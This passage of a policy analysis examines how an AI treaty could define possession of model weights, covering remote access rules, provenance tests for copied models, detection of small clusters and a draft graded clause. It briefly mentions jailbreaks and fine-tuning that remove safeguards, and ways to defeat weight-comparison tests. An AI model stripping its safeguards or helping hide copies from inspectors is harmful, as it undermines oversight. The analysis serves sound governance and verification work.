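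The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's legislation tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate's Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators. On 30 July, the law firm Freshfields' briefing *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote and might pass as part of the annual defence bill. By then, Representative Mike Lawler had offered the same text as an amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

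IAPS compares the two versions, and the differences are large enough to decide whether the law would reach state F:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| To what | Any item subject to American export law | Items on the Commerce Department's control list |
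| Through what | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| A business in F that uses R by API | Covered, if the Secretary finds a serious risk | Not covered |

The sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, which the Bureau of Industry and Security has since addressed in its November rule. But the House text is broad enough to cover chatbots. It would cover them even if a court held that a model is not an "item", because the chips certainly are items, and anyone in another country whose request runs on them is using them remotely. The Act would only give the Bureau power to make rules, so someone in F who uses R would break no law until the Bureau wrote a rule covering that use.

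IAPS thinks the Senate version is too narrow because someone can train a model through a managed service without renting bare machines. It wants the Senate to add managed services but is more cautious about adding finished software. IAPS argues that if Congress wants the Bureau to control access to models, it should say so and set limits, so that the government doesn't have to stretch powers written for something else.

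Both versions list remote access alongside exports, re-exports and transfers, without redefining "export" to include it. A treaty could likewise list remote access alongside possession, without redefining "possession".

### How cybercrime treaties separate access from possession

A similar gap arose in treaties on child abuse images. The Budapest Convention covers procuring and possessing such images, but not merely viewing them. As more people viewed the images on websites without saving them, prosecutors in some countries could not show possession.

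The Council of Europe's 2007 Lanzarote Convention, which protects children against sexual exploitation, lists access separately instead of broadening the meaning of possession. Article 20 covers producing, offering, distributing, procuring and possessing child sexual abuse material, as well as "knowingly obtaining access" to it through information and communication technologies. According to the convention's explanatory report, the access offence is meant for people who view images online without downloading them. They must intend to visit the site and know what is there, which repeated visits or payment can help to prove.

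Because access is a separate offence, governments could also accept it on different terms. A party may opt out of the access offence completely, but may opt out of the possession offence only for narrow categories, such as wholly simulated images. States that worried about punishing people for what appeared on their screens could therefore still join.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, also lists access and possession separately. Article 14 groups "accessing" the material with soliciting and procuring it. A separate paragraph covers "possessing or controlling" material stored on a computer system or another storage medium.

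These treaties are good models for wording, but not for how severely to treat access. Someone who views an abuse image sees all of it, so viewing does much of the same harm as keeping a copy. A customer in F sees only a few paragraphs that R produced, and cannot run R again without the operator's help. This difference justifies lighter duties for access, and none for most customers.

### Leaving access out

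The simplest treaty rule would follow the cut-off test and leave access out. It would not cover the businesses or people in F, or anyone else among the more than one billion people who use AI, unless they also held weights. F's government would have nothing to declare. The duties would fall on the laboratory in A and, where it can read the weights, the cloud firm in B.

This rule would let C's ministry give up its copy and buy the same service instead. On the cautious figures used earlier, one copy of R produces about 300,000 answers of 1,000 tokens a day. At $20 per million tokens, the ministry could buy that many for

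300,000 × 1,000 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $6,000 a day,

or about $2.2 million a year. If the laboratory also removed the safeguards, the ministry could do nearly everything it does now.

That would still be an improvement for the agreement's purposes. The laboratory could see how much the ministry was using R and could stop the service, and A's government could order it to do so. The ministry could not pass the model to an ally or keep it after leaving the agreement. This may be enough for negotiators who mainly fear that R will spread, but they need some rule on access if they fear what C would do with R in the near term.

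### Counting only privileged access

A narrower rule could cover customers whose access gives them close to what a holder of the weights has. It would need a separate trigger for each of three privileges, because a customer may have one without the others.

*No safeguards* is the easiest condition to justify. One set of weights can support two very different services, as Fable and Mythos show, so the rule has to depend on the service as well as the model. This condition would apply to a bank in F that gets R without its usual restrictions to look for holes in its own software. The laboratory would know who these customers are because it chooses them. Someone who jailbreaks the ordinary service also gets past the safeguards, but the laboratory may not know who that is. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak. It would therefore be fairer to make the operator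 look for jailbreaks and fix them than to treat everyone who jailbreaks the service as a possessor.

*Fine-tuning* is harder to classify. A business that trains R on its own invoices needs no supervision, but a customer who trains R to stop refusing requests has removed a safeguard. The rule could cover fine-tuned versions that the operator has not checked and exempt those that still refuse what the original refused.

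The agreement would need to define *very large volume* with a number. The daily output of one loaded copy is a natural threshold, since a customer who buys 300,000 answers a day gets as much use from R as the ministry with its four servers. But E's firm needed only five million answers in total, or about 83,000 a day over two months, which is well below that threshold. The agreement would therefore need a cumulative limit as well as a daily one. Operators would also need to add up accounts with the same owner, because a buyer could otherwise divide its orders among many names, as the distillation campaigns against Claude did.

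A cumulative limit would also cover ordinary firms. A company in F that answers 20,000 customer queries a day with R would reach five million in about eight months. That may be acceptable if the operator only has to register the company's name and purpose, but it would be excessive if the company became a "possessor".

In F, a rule with these three triggers would probably reach some banks and government agencies, businesses with their own versions of R, and the largest buyers. It would exclude nearly all chatbot users. The Mythos exemption gives an idea of the first trigger's scale, since the annex listed hundreds of institutions.

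### Counting all access

If all access counted as possession, everyone in F who used R would possess a covered model, and so would everyone elsewhere whose chatbot ran on one. Many would not know it. For example, a hospital may buy scheduling software from a company that sends some of the work to R, and the hospital's staff may never have heard of the laboratory.

The duties that go with possession would make little sense for these people, who have no files to declare, hand over or delete. F's government could comply only by blocking the service, and F would be in breach if even one student bypassed the block. The June order was narrower, because it applied only to foreigners and to two models from one company, yet Anthropic could not carry it out without cutting off its American customers too. Checking every user's passport would make the rule workable, but then nobody could ask an AI a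 question without an identity check.

The best argument for counting all access as possession is that most of a model's benefits, and many of its dangers, come from using it. An agreement might achieve little if it tightly controlled the files but let A sell unlimited answers to the whole world. But if the negotiators think R is too dangerous for anyone to use, they can forbid the operator to run it, and that one duty on one company ends every customer's access.

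This is also why an agreement would do better to regulate access separately from possession, by placing duties on whoever supplies it. The operator would report privileged customers, refuse those the agreement excludes, and suspend the service in a defined emergency. Users would only need to be barred from lying about who they are and from knowingly bypassing the limits.

### Depending on a service that another state can stop

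The cut-off test reassures A and worries F, because if F accepts that its people may use R but never hold it, A's government or a court in A can end that use within hours.

In June, allies of the United States lost access to the two models, and their cyber capabilities suffered, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The first exemption went only to American institutions, and Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at their new dependence on Washington. Semafor also reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. A state in F's position might therefore have to change its business relations with a third country to keep its access.

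How much losing access matters depends on what else F can use. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, and Willison was using Opus 4.8 for programming the next day. Losing a frontier model for less than three weeks is mostly an inconvenience if the previous model can do the same job. It would be much worse if F's hospitals had built their systems around R, or if F were defending its networks against an attacker who could still use it.

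F's obvious remedy is to get a copy of the weights. An agreement that makes access unreliable therefore gives states a reason to seek possession, including some that would otherwise have remained customers. Nuclear diplomats have faced the same difficulty with reactor fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises states without nuclear weapons a share in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but a state that imports its fuel has to trust the supplier. The International Atomic Energy Agency now keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which eligible countries can buy if their normal supply fails for political reasons.

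A reserve for AI would be harder to set up than one for uranium, which can sit in a warehouse until someone needs it. R needs chips, electricity and engineers every day. The state hosting the reserve could also switch it off. Two reserves, in states that seldom agree, would be safer for F but would add two more places from which R could leak.

The agreement could more easily regulate when A may cut F off. It might require 90 days' notice for cutoffs made for commercial or diplomatic reasons and allow immediate suspension only for a specific danger, with a review by the agreement's technical body within two weeks. Lutnick could still have sent his letter under such a rule, but he would have had to produce the evidence. A would resist, since it might prefer selling answers to sharing weights largely because it can withdraw access at once without having to convince anyone.

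## Checking who holds a copy

An agreement can forbid a government ministry to keep a copy of a model, but if nobody can find out whether it has, the rule mainly binds governments that would have complied anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. A rule that can't be checked still deters companies with cautious lawyers and gives other states grounds to act if a violation comes to light. But governments will give up more for a rule they can check, so a drafter should know what an outside inspector could verify.

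### A register of storage sites

The easiest check is to make every lawful holder list where its copies are. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, already asks for such a list. Its security rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, call for a "secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that store a model's weights, and for alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage. A laboratory that follows the Code would mostly have to show inspectors a list it already keeps.

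The Code's registry is the company's own record, though, and it covers only unreleased weights. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, a group that does not include C's ministry. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

A treaty register would make violations easier to prove. Finding R at an unlisted address would be enough to establish a breach, whatever the holder planned to do with it. Inspectors could also compare the laboratory's list with the cloud firm's records in B. But a register only helps inspectors with the places they visit, and a government that hides a copy will leave it off the list.

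### Matching a found file

The register could store a hash of each version of R. An inspector who finds a suspicious file can calculate its hash in minutes and look for a match. The hash reveals nothing about the weights, so the laboratory has little reason to withhold it.

Any alteration to a copy defeats this check, so it catches only careless holders. It is more useful for confirming that a declared copy is what the holder claims. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using confidential computing attestations to show that the model in service is the one inspectors tested. They estimated that this was one to four years away, and were unsure whether existing chips could be made secure enough against a government.

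### Testing whether one model descends from another

D's 4-bit copy would not match any registered hash. A definition that covers every file "computed from" R's weights therefore needs a test of descent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give one of the simplest, which needs only the models' answers:

1. The inspectors choose perhaps 1,000 short random prompts. They avoid any like "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way.
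2. They give each prompt to R and to the suspect model, and count how often both produce the same next token.
3. They count how often the suspect agrees with each of several *control models*, which are similar to R in purpose but cannot be the suspect's ancestors.
4. They check whether the suspect agrees with R significantly more often than with every one of the controls.

Suppose the suspect agrees with R on 420 prompts and with the closest control on 300. The average of the two shares is 0.36, and the standard test for comparing them gives

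z = (0.42 − 0.30) ÷ √(2 × 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 5.6.

Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million tries. If the control had agreed on 400 prompts, z would be only 0.9, and the inspectors could not conclude anything. Testing against ten controls gives ten chances for a fluke, so the method tightens the usual 5 percent standard. The clearest of the ten comparisons must be significant at the 0.5 percent level, the next at 0.56 percent, and so on.

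Poorly chosen controls can produce false matches or hide real ones. If R were a coding model and the controls were not, any other coding model would look like its descendant. When Nikolić and colleagues drew only four controls at random from a mixed collection, more than 90 percent of the matches were wrong. A control that descends from R causes the opposite error, because it makes a real descendant's similarity to R look ordinary.

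Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, test whether one model derives from another by looking for shared mistakes, since good models tend to agree on correct answers anyway. They use 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong. On each one, the original firmly gives the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B repeated 39 of the original's 40 wrong answers, while a separately trained Qwen model repeated 10.

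An inspector who can run the suspect's weights can see more. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, feed both models 200 sample texts and record how strongly each layer changes the numbers passing through it:

strength of layer *l* = ‖output of *l* − input of *l*‖ ÷ ‖input of *l*‖.

The method combines this measurement with two related ones to produce a profile of each model, and classifies one model as descended from another if their profiles have a similarity of 0.5 or more. Each profile takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, so an agency could store one for every covered model without holding the weights, provided its inspectors watched the laboratory calculate it.

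| Test | What the inspector needs | Models tested | Related models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | Over 600 | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers | 56 | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs |
| Comparing weights number by number | Weights | 49 | 91.7% | None in 588 unrelated pairs |
| Tang and colleagues | Weights | 56 | 100% | None in 672 unrelated pairs |

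The figures for comparing weights directly come from Tang and colleagues. They left out seven quantized models, which that method cannot handle.

A test with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is not accurate enough to screen large numbers of models on its own. Suppose inspectors use the *Stemma* test on 2,000 models from a sharing site, and 20 of them descend from R. They would find about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 20 others. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their test as the only basis for enforcement. It would work better as a first screen, followed by a test of the weights. Tang and colleagues' test had a perfect score, but 672 pairs are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of nearly half a percent.

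### Altered copies, and models trained on answers

Of the changes someone might make to a copied model, fine-tuning interferes least with identifying it. Tang and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-2-7b with six models that others had made by training it further on subjects such as finance, mathematics and programming. Their test gave similarity scores close to 1 for all six, while comparing the models number by number gave clearly lower scores for some.

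Pruning interferes more with tests that compare weights directly. Tang and colleagues compared the same Llama model, number by number, with versions pruned to 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion weights, and found almost no similarity. A holder can also defeat that comparison with very little effort by shuffling the order of the numbers in one layer and adjusting the next layer to match, which leaves the model working exactly as before. Tang and colleagues' own test uses measurements that do not depend on the order, and they report that it also withstands pruning.

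Quantization can make a copy harder to tell apart from a different model. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the words that models come close to producing in their late layers on 250 fixed questions. The original and its quantized copy scored 0.92 at 8 bits and 0.82 to 0.85 at 4 bits. The highest score between two different models was 0.81, so this test would only just recognise a copy like D's. Tang and colleagues' test did better, correctly matching all the quantized models in its set.

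Distillation is the biggest gap. Wu and colleagues tested five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and each time their test ranked the model that the student had started from first or second, although the teacher was R1. Applied to E's model, the same test would identify the open-weight model the firm began with, not R. Zhang's and Tang's sets also include distilled models but count them as relatives of the other models in their family, so their results don't show that a student can be traced to an unrelated teacher. Checking compliance with a duty to notify the agreement's technical body about distillation would depend mostly on purchase records and witnesses.

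Similar training data can also make unrelated models look related. In Wu and colleagues' results, models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 on average, higher than the 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same original. Tang and colleagues found that three earlier tests, which compare models' internal states directly, wrongly matched between 71 and 100 percent of unrelated pairs. An accused firm could reasonably say that its model resembles the other only because both were trained on similar data from the internet.

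*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a way to answer the defence that a suspect model resembles a laboratory's model only because both were trained on similar data. The laboratory shuffles its training examples at random, and later examples leave stronger traces in the finished model than earlier ones. If the suspect model's answers reflect the laboratory's order, similar data cannot explain the match, since an independent developer would have used a different order. The laboratory would have to register a hash of the order before any dispute. Otherwise it could search for an order that happened to fit the suspect model.

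These tests can help with a serious investigation, but they have been tried on small models. The largest in Zhang's and Tang's sets has 14 billion weights, about one-seventieth as many as R. The two tests that rely on answers also assume that nobody is trying to evade them, and C's ministry would have a strong reason to try. Tang and colleagues did test their method against deliberate evasion, and they report that it still worked as long as the sample texts stayed secret.

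### Watching what large clusters run

Inspectors can also start from the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check what a large cluster is doing: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Alongside the sensors, the operator in B would declare which models ran and when, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the work on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If the registered weights give the same answers, the operator's cluster was probably running R at those times. The power readings would show whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity. Even repeating the work is complicated, because the same model can produce slightly different results for the same request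 on different runs.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such checks, but they expect a determined government could get around the technical ones until much more research is done. Their plan also covers only the use of thousands of chips for months. The data centre in B, with 1,600 chips, is near the bottom of that range, and C's ministry, with 32, is far below it.

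Some proposed controls would not help with possession. Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of chips, perhaps 128 to a group, so that the groups cannot train a model together but can still answer text requests. This would help enforce a limit on training, but C could still run R, which fits within one group.

Chips could instead be designed to run only models on an approved list. Scher (2026) considers this option in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* but notes that the closest precedent, copy protection on films and software, has a poor record. An approved list would also work only on chips that inspectors already monitor.

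### Why nobody can prove that a copy is gone

Suppose C agrees to give up R and invites inspectors to watch the ministry wipe its servers. Watching the wipe would show the inspectors that those servers are empty, but not whether someone took home a copy on a drive the week before.

An inspector can get convincing proof that a single disk does not hold R. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a method for small devices that would also work on a disk in principle. The inspector fills the whole disk with random data and then asks for it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a disk that returns all of it has no room left for R. The inspector would have to make sure the disk had no hidden capacity and was not passing the data to another machine.

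The method cannot be extended to a whole country, because inspectors would need to know about every disk in it. Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium a plant produced with what remains and investigate any shortfall. Copying a file uses up no material, so it leaves no shortfall to investigate. Logs of every copy would help if an outsider had kept them from the start, but C's ministry obtained R secretly and writes its own logs.

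In practice, the other parties to an agreement can obtain a signed declaration of deletion, checks on the disks that C admits to having, and interviews with the people who ran them. The declaration is useful mainly because a copy found later would prove that C had lied.

### Confining the weights from the start

Checking who holds a copy would be easier if spare copies had never existed. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in the data centre that trained it, or in a few monitored sites, with security strong enough that the weights cannot leave. Inspectors would then know where every copy was running. Scher and Thiergart consider this the most promising way to monitor all use of a model.

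Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this method as medium, and say it needs very good security but is otherwise straightforward. Ordinary security keeps outsiders away from the weights, but here it must also stop the laboratory's own staff and the host country's government. Foreign experts would probably have to help design the security and check it continuously. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method would take one to five years to develop, with a lot of early investment. Scher's 2026 paper adds that company security is unlikely to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

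A laboratory could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but those chips may not be secure enough. It could also keep one layer of the model at a central site, so that nobody else could run the model without contacting that site. This second option is speculative, since the missing layer would have to be very hard to recreate.

R is already in four states, so it is too late to confine it. Confinement of a successor would have to begin during training, because each checkpoint is a complete copy of the model. Confinement would also make F even more dependent on the few states with approved sites.

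### When the violation is small

A hidden copy does little harm until someone runs it, so perhaps inspectors could look for the chips needed to run it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well that works as the hidden site gets smaller. The last two rows apply the paper's ratio of about one kilowatt per chip to R.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see |
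|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A cooling plant far too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 32 (R at 16 bits) | About 32 kilowatts | Four servers in a room |
| 8 (R at 4 bits) | About 8 kilowatts | One server, drawing about as much as a home car charger |

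Satellites can mostly find sites of 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding them. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, since millions of ordinary businesses use 100 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They note that the 10,000-chip figure rests on one public study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

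Sales records narrow the search, but not by enough. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. More than 30,000 copies of R could run on those chips if they were H100s. D's firm needs only one server of eight H100s. Scher calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that would reliably find all such clusters.

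Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work are probably the best ways to find a secret project. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a way to follow up on a tip. A member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, though no state has ever used this power.

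Baker and colleagues point out that how much informants help depends on how many people know about a copy and how loyal they are. To use R, C's ministry needs engineers to run it and analysts to read its answers, and any of them might talk, but one person can keep a copy on a drive in a safe. A government that catches C through intelligence may not want to reveal how it knows, and other states would then have to take its word.

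### Holding, hosting, running and access compared

From easiest to hardest to check, the four activities come out like this:

| What the rule covers | Best available check | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting R for others | Site visits, and the host's records of customers and chips | A single rented server |
| Access to R | The operator's accounts, plus test purchases by inspectors | Buyers using false names, and an operator that hides customers |
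| Running R | Monitoring of declared clusters, and informants | C's four servers and D's one |
| Holding R | A register, tests on any files found, and informants | Almost any copy that its holder keeps quiet about |

Hosting is the easiest to check because hosts are easy to find and keep billing records. Access is second, but only if the duty falls on the supplier, because inspectors can examine one operator's records but could not feasibly check millions of users. Inspectors can also ask the questions from *Stemma* through an ordinary user account to see whether a service is secretly using R.

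It is easy to check whether someone is running R in B and very hard in C. A rule on running R is still easier to check than a rule on holding it, because running it requires chips, power and several people, any of which could lead inspectors to it. Compression narrows this difference, and at 4 bits someone who runs R is nearly as hard to find as someone who only stores it.

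## Writing the definition and testing it on hard cases

If possession is yes-or-no, every possessor gets the same duties. The cloud firm in B would have to do everything the laboratory in A must do, and the customers in F would have either all of those duties or none. A drafter can avoid this by assigning duties according to each party's relation to the model. Holders would declare and secure their copies, hosts would report customers and admit inspectors, and operators would limit how people use the model. API customers would have no duty, or only a duty about distillation. A company with two roles would have both sets of duties.

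### A clause with graded duties

The clause below is the author's illustration and does not come from any treaty or draft. The "Technical Body" is the agreement's staff of experts and inspectors.

> 1. A *covered model* is a model on the Technical Body's list, or any file computed directly or indirectly from a listed model's weights that can run as a model or be turned back into one.
> 2. A person *holds* a covered model by having any copy that the person can read or get the key to, or part of a copy under an arrangement to combine the parts or run them jointly. A person who can run a copy that nobody else can stop also holds it.
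> 3. Only a person approved by the Technical Body may hold a covered model. A holder declares where every copy is, secures it, and supplies it only to another approved holder.
> 4. A firm that rents out computing asks its large customers whether they will run a covered model, reports those it knows or has cause to suspect will do so, and admits inspectors.
> 5. An operator runs a covered model only within the limits of its approval.
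> 6. Anyone who knowingly uses a covered model's outputs to help train a model whose total training exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP notifies the Technical Body first. A customer who receives only outputs has no other duty.
> 7. A person who did not know of a copy, and had no cause to suspect it, is not in breach if the person declares it within 30 days of learning of it. A state counts as knowing whatever its agencies know and whatever reasonable inquiries would have shown.
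> 8. "Person" includes a state, a company and the Technical Body. Each party applies this article to its own agencies everywhere, to everyone in places under its jurisdiction or control, and to its companies abroad. Each party also secures any copy in those places that has no approved holder.

The wording does the following:

- "On the Technical Body's list" means that nobody has to work out whether a model exceeds a threshold.
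- "Computed from its weights" covers D's 4-bit copy and any fine-tuned version. "Can run as a model" leaves out statistics about the weights, and adapters on their own.
- "Can read or get the key to" excludes a firm that stores only scrambled data.
- "Nobody else can stop" covers a ministry that runs R on locked machines it cannot copy from.
- "Large customers" needs a number, which belongs in an annex because chips keep getting faster.
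- "Within the limits of its approval" lets the Technical Body set different limits for a research institute and a public service, including limits on privileged access.
- "With the help of" covers using R as a grader as well as training on its answers.
- "Anyone" includes the laboratory itself. A developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and distil it into a product below the treaty's threshold, a route that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes.

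Paragraph 6 requires notice and does not ban distillation. A ban would be shorter but would meet strong resistance. In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, called distillation a widely used technique and opposed "sweeping restrictions" on it, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They wanted targeted rules against unlawful copying. Two months later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models, so even a company that says its models were distilled may prefer a narrow rule.

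### The one-sentence alternative

The plainest alternative is a single sentence: *No party may possess a covered model without approval, and to possess a model means to hold its weights.*

Most disputes under the plain text would be about facts, such as whether inspectors found R's weights on a disk. Under the graded clause, governments could agree on what happened and still argue over the meaning of "arrangement" or "cause to suspect". The plain text would also cause some arguments about meaning. D's firm would say its rounded numbers are not R's weights, and the cloud firm in B would say it only stores files that the laboratory holds.

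The plain text is also easier to ratify. A legislature could create one offence instead of separate rules for holders, cloud firms, operators and developers. In the worked example, the plain text would bind at most four organisations: the laboratory, the cloud firm, C's ministry and perhaps D's firm. The graded clause would also bind E's firm and every company that rents machines to large customers, though most of these companies will never handle R.

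The 1963 nuclear test ban shows that a narrow treaty can be easier to agree on but can also let the activity continue in another form. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical findings. The negotiators left underground tests out, and the treaty was in force within months. A treaty banning all tests did not follow until 1996 and has still not taken effect. However, both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after the 1963 ban, underground. An AI treaty that covered only holding model weights might similarly push governments towards whatever it left out, such as renting unrestricted access.

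Finke describes a similar trade-off in choosing the conditions for relaxing an AI agreement. Conditions that track the real risk more accurately are usually harder to verify. Finke would put accuracy first if governments feared AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. By that reasoning, frightened governments should choose the graded clause, and governments that mainly want a first agreement should choose the sentence.

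Another argument for the short text is that no definition will stop weights from spreading. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares published weights to encryption software, which governments failed to contain, rather than to centrifuges. It recommends graduated oversight of hardware, with routine logs for everyone and closer scrutiny when something looks wrong. A negotiator who accepts this argument should not spend months on the possession article. The comparison is weaker for closed models like R, which are held by a few organisations that have good reasons to guard them.

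The drafter can also combine the two by putting the sentence in the treaty and the graded duties in an annex that is easier to change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, lets its technical body propose new definitions, and that body's head can change some thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. The United States and China can each veto the result. Legislatures would have to ratify the sentence knowing that the annex might change, and some would refuse.

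### Six hard cases

| Case | "Possess means hold the weights" | Graded clause |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator has the weights for a month | Possesses R | Holds R, under an approval with an end date |
| An inspectorate receives final models | Not bound, because it is not a party | Holds them, with a holder's duties |
| Servers in an embassy store R | The embassy's government possesses R | The same, and it must declare the copy |
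| The laboratory goes bankrupt | Depends on who takes over the files | The trustee needs approval, and A secures the files until then |
| An intelligence service has stolen a copy | Its government possesses R | The same, whether or not ministers knew |
| A state hosts a copy without knowing | Unclear | No breach if it had made reasonable inquiries and declares the copy in time |

*The evaluator.* Governments increasingly want outsiders to test models before release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with compulsory audits of large models. GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, reports in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* that a US executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release.

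"Access" could mean an account or the files. An evaluator with an account is a privileged customer and holds nothing under either text, but one that receives the files becomes a holder on the first day. The time limit gives little protection, because in 30 days the evaluator could copy R about 1,600 times over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Under the plain text, the evaluator needs the same permission as a permanent holder. The graded clause allows a temporary approval for a named building, but nobody can confirm at the end that the evaluator kept no copy. Testing on the laboratory's own machines, with no way to copy the files out, is safer and avoids the question of whether the evaluator is a holder.

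The technical body that acts as the inspectorate in MIRI's draft would become a holder, because it could request finished models from monitored training runs. Most of these models would be much smaller than R. But monitoring also covers further training of R that uses more than 10²² FLOP, a threshold reached after only about 1.7 billion tokens, so the body could request a complete fine-tuned copy of R. After a few years, it might hold models from more laboratories than any government does.

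The plain text does not cover this at all, because a treaty binds only its parties and the inspectorate is not a party. Paragraph 8 of the graded clause therefore names the Technical Body.

MIRI's draft also leaves unclear where those models could go next. Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates", while Article XIII lets a model's owner refuse other states access. If weights are information, the body would have to give both countries a British laboratory's model under the first rule, but the model's owner could refuse under the second. A lawyer would probably argue that the more specific rule prevails. It would be safer to state that "information" excludes weights, and to have the body's staff examine models where they already are. The draft comes close to this by forbidding inspectors to remove storage devices or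 data from a training site.

An embassy is on the host country's territory, but the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars the host's officials from entering without permission. It also bars them from opening diplomatic bags, which could hold a drive containing R. Under MIRI's draft, "the nation in which the site is present" must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a demand for a challenge inspection, but the host country has no right to let them into an embassy.

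Both texts correctly make the embassy's own government responsible. The graded clause also requires that government to declare the copy, since paragraph 8 applies to a state's agencies everywhere. Inspection would still be difficult, because no government wants foreign experts near the equipment that encrypts its cables. A flat ban on keeping covered models in diplomatic premises would be simpler, and few embassies could claim to need such a model.

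The ban would have to cover more than embassies. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg has given the site immunity similar to an embassy's. A state could ask a friendly government for the same arrangement and fill the site with AI chips. Military bases need a different rule, because a ban there would be hard to negotiate. MIRI's draft allows sensitive sites to replace some physical access by foreign inspectors with automated checks, which might be acceptable on a base.

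*The bankrupt laboratory.* Suppose the laboratory in A goes bankrupt and a court appoints a trustee to sell its assets to repay its creditors. R may be the most valuable of those assets. Other sensitive data has been sold in bankruptcy. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a $305 million sale included the genetic data of about 15 million customers.

Under the plain text, the trustee possesses R on receiving the passwords, and so breaches the agreement just by doing the job. If nobody has the passwords, R may have no possessor, even though its files are still on disks in two countries. The graded clause requires A and B to secure the copies on their territory until the trustee is approved, and allows R to be sold only to approved holders. Creditors will dislike this because it excludes buyers who might pay more. The first weeks are the most dangerous, since the security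 staff may be among the first to leave.

A could instead order the trustee to delete R, but it probably could not prove that every copy was gone, a problem that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also raises. Deletion would cost the creditors a great deal and still leave other governments unsure whether copies remained. Selling R to a known holder under inspection may reassure those governments more.

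If C's ministry got a stolen copy of R from the country's intelligence service, C is in breach under both texts. Under the plain text, C's foreign minister could still say that the government knew nothing about it, a defence that paragraph 7 removes. The claim may be true, since intelligence services often keep such things from other ministries.

The harder problem is that declaring the model would require C to admit to the theft and lose the model, and C would still be suspected of keeping a copy. The agreement could offer a short amnesty when it takes effect, perhaps 90 days, in which a state can declare stolen copies without penalty. Guaranteed API access afterwards would give C a further reason to declare. A would object to rewarding a thief, but it cannot get its secret back either way, and inspectors can watch a declared copy.

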